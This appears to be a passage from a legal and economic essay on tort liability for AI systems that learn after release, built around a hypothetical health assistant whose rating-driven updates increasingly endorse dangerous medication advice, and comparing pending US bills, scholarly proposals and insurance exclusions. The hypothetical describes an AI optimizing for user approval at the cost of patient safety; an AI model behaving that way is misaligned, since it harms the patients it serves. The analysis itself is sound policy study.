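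The bill resembles the learned intermediary doctrine but goes much further, because it would also block claims about design. It therefore relies even more on clinicians to catch bad answers, but the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment gave up a correct answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed.

The model specification must include any instructions or scoring guides that the developer gives to human raters whose feedback trains the system. This works for paid annotators, but patients who click thumbs-up usually get no instructions, so the developer would have nothing to publish. The bill also does not expressly require a developer to disclose how heavily it weights patients' ratings. The model card would have to list user ratings as a source of training data, but a clinician could not tell from that entry how the ratings had changed the latest version.

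A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers "a new and material failure mode". A developer that deploys a new version every week can therefore keep its immunity while its documents are four versions out of date. If it misses the deadline, it loses protection only for later harm that the missing update caused.

Suppose clinicians had consulted the health assistant and passed its advice to the patients injured in weeks 6 and 9. The engineer's test on 10 July revealed the failure, so the developer had until 9 August to document it. Both patients were injured before then, on 15 July and 5 August. If a court decided that the developer had discovered the failure when the pharmacist complained on 2 July, the deadline would be 1 August, and the week 9 patient might have a claim. She would still have to show that her clinician would have read the new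 documentation and acted on it.

Recklessness is probably the better argument for both patients. Managers released the sixth update three days after their engineer had recommended a rollback, and a jury could well find that reckless. The patient injured in week 3, when nobody at the developer knew of the problem, could not make this argument and would have to sue her clinician. Even if she won, she might not recover all her damages. In a state with several liability where juries can assign fault to an immune company, she would recover only $80,000 of $200,000 in damages if the jury put 60% of the blame on the developer.

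The definition of an "error" could also give developers of systems that learn less protection for unforeseeable mistakes than for foreseeable ones. It covers false or misleading output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, and failure at a task the product claims to perform. Behaviour that nobody could have foreseen might fit only the second part.

The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker lists no co-sponsors for the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025, and no action after Lummis introduced it in June 2025. The bill's proposed starting date, 1 December 2025, has passed.

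### The CLAIM Act and SAFE AI Act drafts

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, Targeted News Service reported. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes who would benefit more broadly, as people harmed by emerging AI systems.

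None of these accounts mentions learning after release. It would matter less under a standard that does not require proof of carelessness, because a claimant would not have to show that training on ratings was careless. It is harder to say who could bring a claim under the draft. Trahan presented it as a response to harm by AI agents, but the health assistant only answers questions. The patient also used the assistant herself, so she is not a third party in the ordinary sense. The cyclist hit by a driver who had stopped taking his epilepsy medicine is a third party, but would still have to persuade a court that the assistant's advice counts as the conduct of an agent.

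The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is at an even earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026 and are still asking experts to comment on the forthcoming text. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The announcement does not mention lawsuits by injured people or systems that learn after release.

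Civil penalties ordinarily go to the government, so the patient would have to rely on state law unless the final text gives injured people their own claim. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, so it should not take away the patient's existing claims. The incident reports could help the patient if they showed when the developer learned of the problem.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

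In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published two model bills for state legislatures. Neither has legal force until a legislature passes it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* deals with learning more directly than the AI LEAD Act does. It classifies a frontier AI model as a product regardless of the model's "capacity to learn or adapt". A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The bill also treats harmful outputs as part of the product, even if nobody foresaw the particular output. That would help a patient whose complaint is about text the model produced, although a state statute cannot override the First Amendment.

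The health assistant would probably qualify as a frontier model. The definition requires ability in at least two areas of thinking, such as language and reasoning, and the capacity to cause death or serious injury without meaningful human control. It excludes models designed and deployed only for one well-defined task in a constrained environment, but the assistant answers the public's questions about any medicine, which is not a very constrained environment.

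The developer counts as the manufacturer unless it proves that somebody else substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen at release or at its last update, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning and ordinary instructions do not qualify, and neither does any change that the developer should have known its release would make possible.

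Training on ratings falls outside the exception because the developer does it. The telehealth company's fine-tuning, which raised the endorsements from 20 to 500 in 1,000 runs, is a harder case. The developer would argue that such a large change is substantial, and the patient would argue that the fine-tuning was routine, at least if the developer had sold fine-tuning as a service. The bill does not define "routine", but a developer that invited customers to fine-tune its model would probably lose.

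Developers of open models would be more exposed to liability than they are now. If a finished system derives from another company's base model, each frontier developer that contributed would count as a manufacturer. Moonshot could be a manufacturer of the model that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, although it would pay damages only if its own acts were a proximate cause of the harm. Moonshot probably would not be liable under the EU's directive for a defect that Cursor's independent training introduced.

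The bill keeps the existing defect tests but adds factors for courts to consider, including monitoring after release, channels for reporting harm, prompt investigation and withdrawal, and retesting after fine-tuning. A court would assess the model as "designed, released, and maintained", so the patient could use the closed complaint of 2 July and the managers' delay as evidence of a defect, without needing a separate theory about duties after sale.

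The bill would require developers to keep behaviour logs, test results and incident reports for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. Its list of records does not include old versions of the model or users' ratings. An expert would need these to rerun the patient's conversation and repeat the training without the ratings, so a legislature that adopts the bill should add both.

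Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable, so the patient could collect from the developer if the clinic had closed, and a solvent clinic could have to pay a bankrupt developer's share. But a contract requiring the clinic to reimburse the developer would be void, so such a contract could no longer leave a clinic that was 30% at fault with the whole cost.

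The bill may cover too many people. Its definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses a frontier model, even for personal purposes, and its liability extends to companies and people whose acts in training contributed to the harm. That arguably includes a patient who clicked thumbs-up. She should not be liable, because the bill excludes contributions too remote to be a proximate cause, but it would be simpler to exempt ordinary users explicitly.

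The Future of Life Institute's companion bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable without proof of a defect, and would also exempt deployers. It would apply only to catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or 500 substantial injuries from one developer's models within 12 months. After eight updates, the health assistant injures 8 people a month, or 96 a year, across one million monthly conversations about medication. With six million conversations a month, it would injure 576 people a year and could pass the threshold without being more dangerous to each patient. The bill would also cover only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, which many makers of specialised assistants have not done.

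### The scholarly positions

Scholars disagree about how much new liability law is needed. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that conventional tort law can handle many of the cases that seem to defeat it. Courts can ask whether the defendant behaved reasonably or whether the design was defective without having to understand what happened inside the model. For example, a court could compare two versions of the health assistant by their answers.

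Abraham and Sharkey regard the choice between one rule and several as the harder problem. Over the centuries, tort law has moved from many special rules towards a nearly uniform standard of care. They would reverse this for AI, applying negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the use and the type of harm. They expect that treating all AI as a product, or all of it as a service, will usually be unworkable, but the AI LEAD Act makes a uniform choice of this kind. General chatbots are difficult for their approach too, because the same chatbot may advise one person about both a blood thinner and a pension. Courts would therefore have to choose the rule according to the harm rather than the system.

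In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for every physical injury arising from the use of their AI systems, whether or not anyone was at fault. A federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation would set the benefits, an agency would decide the claims, and injured people could no longer bring state tort suits for harms the scheme covers.

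Logue would impose this only when three conditions hold:

- The business can prevent the harm most cheaply and will respond to the cost.
- Consumers will not respond to it, partly because they misjudge risks and partly because their health and disability insurers do not charge more to people who use risky AI products.
- The remaining risk falls on individuals separately, so that the business can insure against it and include the cost in its price.

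Financial advice does not meet the last condition, because a market crash hurts every client at once. Logue would leave financial advice to existing duties of care and loyalty.

The health assistant easily meets the first two conditions. The developer could have ended the danger in a day, and insurers don't ask patients which chatbot they use. Learning after release makes the last condition less secure than it would be for an ordinary medical device. A bad update reaches all users at once, so injuries rise together, as they did when the number of strokes went from 2 to 8 a month. An insurer can cover eight strokes a month, but it would struggle to price cover for a product whose danger next month depends on what users like.

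In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Henderson (2026) opposes strict liability for AI as a category. An AI-enabled treadmill is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot, so one strict rule would ignore large differences in risk. Henderson argues that negligence and product liability are flexible and have handled new technology before, and that no current theory of tort law could justify one system for harm caused by AI and another for all other harm. Specific legislation could deal with potential catastrophes, and insurance could compensate most people whose injuries involve no legal wrong.

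This is a good argument against a rule for all AI, but it does not defeat Logue's proposal, which covers only physical harm and follows from conditions that could apply to any product. Henderson and Logue disagree mainly over insurance. Henderson answers, roughly, that a patient's own health insurance might pay her hospital bills even if the developer did nothing wrong. Logue objects that neither she nor the developer can learn from her premium how dangerous the assistant is.

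The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024. Geistfeld, who would define a malfunction by what consumers expect, leads the drafting. The resulting principles would not bind any court, but many states adopted the product rules in the Restatements, which are not binding either.

### The health assistant under each regime

The table assumes that the patients used the assistant themselves, except where it mentions a clinician.

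| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Who is liable, and when | Behaviour learned after release | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing American law | In force, and varies by state | Developer or clinic, for carelessness; usually only the developer for a defect | No settled rule on updates | Week 3 uncertain, weeks 6 and 9 strong |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill in committee | Developer, for carelessness, a broken promise or a defect; clinic mainly if it modifies or misuses the system | Part of the design | Week 3 better, especially in states that exclude software; weeks 6 and 9 strong |
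| RISE Act | Bill with no recorded progress | Developer immune if a professional used the system, unless it was reckless or its documents were out of date | 30 days to document each version | With a clinician, week 3 loses against the developer and weeks 6 and 9 must prove recklessness or a missed deadline; otherwise as under existing law |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Developer, to third parties, even if it took care | Not mentioned in coverage | May help the cyclist, probably not the patients |
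| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Frontier developers, to the government, through civil penalties | Not mentioned in the announcement | Patients keep their state claims |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Model bill | Developer, distributor and deployer jointly, for a defect | No bar to liability; monitoring and retesting count | Week 3 good, weeks 6 and 9 very strong |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Model bill | Frontier developers, without fault or defect, for catastrophes | Makes no difference | No claim at 96 injuries a year |
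| Logue's compensation scheme | Academic proposal | Manufacturer and deployer, for all physical injuries | Makes no difference | All the patients recover, at scheduled rates |

The choice of regime matters most to the patient injured in week 3. She cannot point to a warning the developer ignored, so she needs a claim about the training procedure. Because she had complained of side effects, there is an 87% chance that the updates caused the advice she received. If testing the updates and limiting the weight of ratings would have prevented five-sixths of the added injuries, there is about a 73% chance they would have prevented hers. She can make this argument today in a state that treats the assistant as a product. The AI LEAD Act would let her make it in every state, and the model bill would let her make it in any state that enacted it.

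The release version would also have injured two of the eight people injured each month, so none of this is enough for them. They could win under a defect test only by showing that the release version's rate of 2 endorsements in 10,000 was already too high. Logue's scheme would compensate them without that proof, raising the number of injuries the businesses pay for from 6 a month to 8.

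## What each regime gives developers a reason to do

Liability rules also influence what developers do before anyone is hurt. A developer deciding whether to test its updates can compare the cost of testing with the damages that testing would avoid, and the result depends partly on which rule courts will apply. Economists usually analyse such decisions with a model from Steven Shavell, a professor at Harvard Law School.

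### Shavell's model

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, starts with an injurer who can spend money to make an accident less likely. The best amount of care for society is the amount that makes this total as small as possible:

cost of care + (probability of an accident × harm)

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both its care and the harm, so it chooses the amount of care that minimises the total. Under negligence, it pays for the harm only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires that same amount, the injurer will take exactly that much, since taking less would expose it to liability and taking more would gain it nothing. The two rules then produce the same care, but a court applying negligence has to work out how much care was best and how much the injurer took, whereas under strict liability it needs to know only the harm.

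The rules differ in their effect on the level of activity, meaning how much people do something rather than how carefully. Even careful drivers sometimes hit people. Strict liability makes drivers pay for those accidents too, which gives them a reason to skip trips that aren't worth the risk. Under negligence, careful drivers don't pay for them, so they drive too much.

Shavell's strict liability is stricter than most American product law, because an injurer in his model pays for every injury it causes, whether or not the product was defective. The risk-utility test gives a developer much the same incentives as negligence, since both depend on whether a precaution was worth its cost. Logue's compensation scheme is closer to Shavell's strict liability.

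### Whether the checks pay for themselves

Suppose learning from users earns the health assistant's developer an extra $1.0 million a month, because patients like the assistant more. Testing each update and limiting the weight of ratings would cost $0.3 million a month and cut the added harm from $1.2 million to $0.2 million. Without learning, the developer earns nothing extra and adds no harm. The calculation leaves out the injuries that the release version would have caused anyway, because they are the same in every case.

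If the $1.0 million is a fair measure of what learning is worth, society does best when the developer lets the system learn with the checks in place, which leaves a net benefit of $0.5 million a month. Learning without the checks produces a net loss of $0.2 million a month.

The developer does not pay for all of the harm, because some victims never recover damages. A patient may not suspect the assistant, may be unable to afford a lawsuit, or may lack the evidence to win one. Let *p* be the share of the harm for which victims recover damages.

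| Rule | Monthly profit from unchecked learning ($ million) | Monthly profit from checked learning ($ million) | Checks pay if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 1.0 − 1.2*p* | 0.7 | *p* is above 25% |
| Strict liability | 1.0 − 1.2*p* | 0.7 − 0.2*p* | *p* is above 30% |
| Full shield for a developer that warned the clinic | 1.0 | 0.7 | Never |

Under negligence, the checks end the developer's liability, so running them is profitable if $1.2*p* million is more than the $0.3 million they cost. Under strict liability, the developer still owes $0.2*p* million after running the checks. They save the developer only $1.0*p* million, so the threshold is higher. If *p* is 28%, unchecked learning earns $664,000 a month. Checked learning earns $700,000 under negligence but only $644,000 under strict liability, so the developer runs the checks only under negligence.

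That five-point advantage depends on a careless developer paying for all six added injuries, although the checks would have prevented only five. If courts could identify those five and award damages only for them, unchecked learning would earn 1.0 − 1.0*p* and the negligence threshold would also be 30%. Weil considers the need to prove causation a reason to prefer strict liability, because it is hard to prove what better testing of an opaque model would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often accept weaker proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

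More importantly, *p* may differ between the two rules. Patients who have to prove carelessness will probably win less often. Suppose they recover 20% of the harm under negligence and 40% under strict liability. Under negligence, the developer then earns $760,000 without the checks and $700,000 with them. Under strict liability, it earns $520,000 without them and $620,000 with them, so it runs the checks only under strict liability. Rules that help victims prove their cases, such as Europe's disclosure duty, can therefore change a developer's behaviour more than the choice between negligence and strict liability.

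The rules on causation can also make *p* change abruptly. If overall rates are the only evidence, a patient wins only if the updates have more than doubled the rate of dangerous advice. A developer that held the rate at 3.8 in 10,000 would pay nothing for the 1.8 injuries it added each month, which cost $360,000. After the eighth update, all eight people injured that month could win, and the developer would pay $1.6 million for $1.2 million of added harm. This gives it a strong reason to keep the rate from doubling, but little reason to prevent a smaller rise.

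One remedy for a low *p* is to raise the damages. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) shows that if injurers pay for only a share of the harm they cause, courts should multiply the damages by one over that share. If patients recover for a fifth of the harm, each successful patient should receive five times her loss, so that the developer's expected bill equals the full harm. American courts can award punitive damages, but they ordinarily reserve them for conduct that is reckless or worse, and they do not calculate them from the number of victims who never sued.

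### A shield for developers that warn the clinic

If a warning to the clinic protected the developer from every claim, *p* would be zero. Unchecked learning would earn $1.0 million and checked learning $0.7 million, however many patients were hurt. The learned intermediary doctrine still allows design claims, but the RISE Act would come close to full protection for systems that professionals use.

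A partial shield can have the same effect. Suppose patients are compensated for half the harm they suffer when using the assistant at home, and 60% of all harm comes through clinics, where the developer is immune. The developer then pays for only 20% of the total harm, and unchecked learning is more profitable under either rule. The developer would also have a reason to sell more of its service through clinics.

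If the clinics were liable instead, they might press the developer to run the checks. A clinic with 10,000 medication conversations a month would face about $12,000 a month in added harm from the unchecked assistant and $2,000 from the checked one. A hundred such clinics would account for all the assistant's medication conversations, and each could pay $3,000 a month towards the checks and still save $7,000. Shavell likewise argues that customers who know exactly how risky a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the maker a reason to improve it even without liability. But a clinic cannot see how the developer weights ratings, and it has far too few conversations at this scale to find out for itself.

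### Activity levels and care that courts cannot see

Strict liability has two advantages that the table leaves out. One is its effect on activity levels, meaning whether and how much developers use this kind of learning. Suppose the developer is considering it for a second assistant, where the checks and the harm would be the same but the learning would bring in only $0.4 million a month. Even with the checks, society would lose $0.1 million a month. Under negligence, the developer would go ahead, because it would make a profit of $0.1 million a month while patients bore the remaining harm. Under strict liability, it would lose $0.1 million a month if every victim recovered, and would drop the plan. With partial recovery, it would drop the plan only if *p* were above 50%.

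Ramakrishnan doubts that this difference matters much for AI. Weil argues that a developer is not liable for negligence when its model causes harm that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan answers that a court can treat the release itself as careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to use. He is right about a model that nobody should have released, but less convincing about smaller choices over how much learning to allow, such as whether to retrain weekly or monthly, or whether a second product needs to learn at all. A jury would be unlikely to call either choice careless if the developer had tested every update.

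Strict liability's other advantage is that it rewards care that courts cannot easily observe. Shavell's 2005 survey gives the example of how often drivers check the rear-view mirror. Shavell (2018) adds texting at the wheel, which drivers might risk under negligence because they expect it to be hard to prove. For a developer, such care might include an engineer considering which patients are most likely to reward bad advice, or research into a better reward signal. Suppose this work costs $20,000 a month and would prevent half of the one added injury that remains after the checks, saving $100,000. Courts would not notice if it were missing, so a developer that had run the documented tests would save nothing under negligence by doing it. Under strict liability, the work pays for itself if *p* is above 20%.

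### Developers that cannot pay

Damages can deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 in assets, who will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Such injurers take too little care and engage in too much risky activity.

The problem is less severe under negligence. Suppose all claims against the health assistant's developer arrive after a year, when the owners have taken out the earnings and the company holds $5 million. Patients can recover for all the added harm until that money runs out.

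| Over one year | Profit, less damages paid |
|---|---|
| Unchecked learning | $12.0 million − $5.0 million = $7.0 million |
| Checked learning, negligence | $8.4 million |
| Checked learning, strict liability | $8.4 million − $2.4 million = $6.0 million |

The developer runs the checks under negligence but not under strict liability. The checks are worth their cost only if the developer holds at least $3.6 million under negligence, or at least $6 million under strict liability. Taking care is worth more under negligence because it removes the liability completely.

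A legislature could require developers to hold a minimum amount of money, or make another company with some control over the developer liable. Neither would help much if the potential damages exceeded any company's assets, which is Ramakrishnan's concern about catastrophes. He adds that a developer that already expects ruinous damages has little left to lose, so it may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

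### Records, tests and the incentive not to look

The calculation so far treats *p* as fixed, but the developer can influence it. Suppose patients recover compensation for half the harm when the developer keeps old versions and conversation logs, and for a fifth when it deletes them. With unchecked learning, deleting these records raises the developer's monthly profit from $400,000 to $760,000, more than it can earn with the checks under either rule. A developer that would have run the checks may therefore stop running them and stop keeping records.

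Under negligence, a careful developer has a reason to keep records, because they help prove that it took care. Under strict liability, proving this would not excuse it from paying compensation, and deleting the records would save it $60,000 a month.

Ramakrishnan argues more broadly that liability discourages companies from investigating their own products. A test that finds a danger also creates evidence that the product can cause harm and that the company knew. In the health assistant case, the engineer's test of 10 July turned a debatable claim into a strong one for patients injured afterwards. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI than for most products, because outsiders depend heavily on developers to discover the risks and regulators do less to make developers test.

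Market pressure already creates part of this incentive, because bad test results can damage a company's reputation even if nobody sues. Replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve the problem either, because evidence of recklessness could still lead to punitive damages and evidence about causation would become more damaging to the developer. Ramakrishnan compares a developer that hosts a model on its own servers, where it can log misuse, with one that publishes the weights and keeps no logs. Victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove that the published model was involved, so the causation requirement gives developers a reason to choose the riskier release. Under negligence, the developer at least has to consider that a jury might find that choice careless.

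There are several answers to this argument. A developer can cite its tests as proof of care, and under negligence a court may also hold it responsible for what it should have known. Negligence cases can also reveal hidden information, because plaintiffs have to investigate how the company behaved. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of studies that found reputational harm from litigation deterred companies more than the damages did. If expected bad publicity cost the developer without checks $120,000 a month, checks would save money under negligence once *p* passed 15% instead of 25%.

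Legislatures could also penalize developers for failing to look for harm. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against developers that cause harm and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose it, or did not employ competent independent investigators. He doubts that such penalties would be enough and concludes that the law must require investigation before harm occurs. His doubts are reasonable for unfamiliar dangers, such as a model that evades human control, because nobody can yet specify every test a developer should run. They are less persuasive for the health assistant, because a statute could require the developer to compare the assistant with its release version and presume causation if the developer deleted either version, so that deletion would raise *p* instead of lowering it.

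### Useful learning, customers' training and disclaimers

Strict liability can also give a developer reason to prevent learning that makes people safer. Suppose weekly learning would help the second assistant recognise emergencies and so prevent $1.6 million of other injuries a month, for which the developer would not have been liable. Society would gain $1.5 million a month, but under strict liability with full recovery the developer would still lose $0.1 million a month, so it would leave the assistant frozen.

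Shavell and Weil would use subsidies to reward benefits that reach other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's reasons for restricting a particular useful capability, and that a separate subsidy for each capability would be very hard to administer. For the second assistant, a payment of more than $0.1 million a month would be enough if the developer received it only while the assistant continued to learn with the checks. The government would have to measure the prevented injuries to know whether the payment was worthwhile.

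A developer could also avoid liability by letting customers do the training. It could sell each clinic a fixed model and a tool for retraining it on the clinic's own ratings, then argue that the clinic had changed the product. This would put the learning where it is hardest to check. Testing would cost $300,000 a month whether a central developer tested one shared model or a clinic tested its own version, but the clinic's tests would prevent only about $10,000 of harm, so a sensible clinic would skip them. A developer has less reason to shift training to customers if it stays liable for changes it authorised or should have foreseen.

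A general disclaimer is even cheaper, costing almost nothing, and it might prevent no injuries. Yet if it cut *p* from 40% to 20%, by persuading patients not to sue or juries to blame the patients, unchecked learning would become more profitable than checked learning under either rule. Courts can reduce this effect by giving a disclaimer little weight unless it changes what patients or clinicians do.

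### Evidence from other industries

Evidence from older products suggests that moderate liability can encourage innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, used American data from the early 1980s to examine how expected liability costs affected manufacturers' research spending and new products. At the average liability cost in their sample, liability increased the intensity of research and development by 15%. The effect was positive at low to moderate costs and negative at very high ones. It was stronger for research into products than into production processes, as one would expect if companies were redesigning products to make them safer.

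In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a sudden, large increase in liability risk for American companies that supplied the polymers in medical implants. They compared implants with other medical devices before and after the increase, and found a large fall in implant patenting but no significant change in patenting by the polymer suppliers.

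The two results are compatible, because a manufacturer that earns most of its income from a product has a reason to make it safer, whereas a supplier that earns little from implants may prefer to leave the market. The health assistant's developer resembles the manufacturer because it profits directly from the assistant's learning. A company that publishes an open model is more like the polymer supplier. It may earn nothing from a clinic's assistant, so treating every contributor as a manufacturer could lead it to stop publishing.

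Neither study can show how an AI developer would handle weekly updates. Research spending and patents measure innovation rather than injuries, and a developer could spend more on research that only made its assistant more popular. Nobody knows where AI companies' liability costs fall on Viscusi and Moore's range, because courts have decided few of the cases against them.

### Insurers and AI exclusions

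Many companies would pay damages through an insurer, which changes their incentives again. If the insurer can see whether the developer runs the checks, it can charge less when they are run. If it charges the same either way and covers all the harm, the developer saves $300,000 a month by skipping the checks and leaves the insurer to pay for the extra injuries. Shavell's 1986 article also explains why poorly funded companies buy too little cover. An injurer with $30,000 that insured against a $100,000 liability would spend 70% of its premium on losses it could never have paid.

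Weekly updates can quickly make a premium out of date, so the insurer could require the developer to report test results and pay more if the rate of dangerous advice passed a fixed limit. This would take much more technical information than insurers usually collect.

Some insurers are choosing to exclude AI instead. Older general liability policies often cover AI losses without mentioning them, which the industry calls "silent AI". In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" any trained system that can create content or responses. Lyons thinks AI risk is hard for insurers to price, because one fault in a system can produce thousands of identical claims at once and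 there is little history of losses.

The number of customers the exclusions affect is unclear. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a review of state filings that found 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. By April, insurers including Chubb, Travelers and AIG had filed to use the forms or their own equivalents. But a filing lets an insurer use an exclusion and does not show how many policies contain it. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the forms told Insurance Journal (2026) that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) still described most insurers' policies as silent on AI.

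If the appliance retailer's chatbot tells a customer to bypass a heater's safety switch and her kitchen burns down, the exclusions might now allow the retailer's general liability insurer to refuse to pay. The retailer would then have a stronger reason to demand a safer chatbot, but the customer might go without compensation if the retailer could not afford the damages. Separate cover may be hard to buy. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that no admitted product (one from a state-licensed insurer) was available to replace the lost cover.

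John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and said there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A colleague added that when AI only changes an existing risk, it may be impossible to separate AI's part in causing a loss. In the retailer's case, the chatbot's answer, the heater and the customer's actions all contributed to the fire, so the insurer and retailer would have to argue over whether the fire arose "out of" AI.

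In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect such gaps to close, noting that cyber insurance also began with small amounts of specialised cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. The forecast is plausible for ordinary AI risks, but it is little help to a customer whose kitchen burns down before the market develops.

### The cost of insuring the same injury twice

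Even if insurers will cover AI, strict liability may be an expensive way to compensate people. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that supporters of broad strict liability overlook the insurance that victims already have. Suppose $120,000 of a patient's $200,000 loss is medical bills that her health insurer would pay. If the developer must insure against the same bills, patients pay for that protection twice, in their health premiums and in the price of the assistant. The overlap shrinks if health insurers can reclaim the money from the damages, but doing so also costs money.

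Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might reduce risk when negligence is hard to prove, but argues that patients are still worse off if the extra safety is worth less to them than the added cost of insurance. Legal expenses add to that cost. Shavell's 2008 entry cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives.

In the health assistant example, the two rules can produce close results. Suppose *p* is high enough that the developer runs the checks under either rule, that every injured patient wins compensation under strict liability, and that nobody sues a careful developer under negligence. Under strict liability, the developer also does the hidden work, which costs $20,000 a month and saves $100,000, a gain of $80,000. But patients then receive $100,000 a month for the remaining half an injury, and administering those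 payments costs at least another $100,000. Strict liability is therefore at least $20,000 a month worse, before counting any duplicate insurance.

If it also stops the second assistant's harmful learning project, it saves another $100,000, for a net gain of $80,000. Geistfeld's argument is therefore strongest where courts can already identify careless developers and most of their learning is worth its risks. It is much weaker where patients cannot prove carelessness, because negligence liability then gives the developer no reason to run the checks, and skipping them costs society $700,000 a month.
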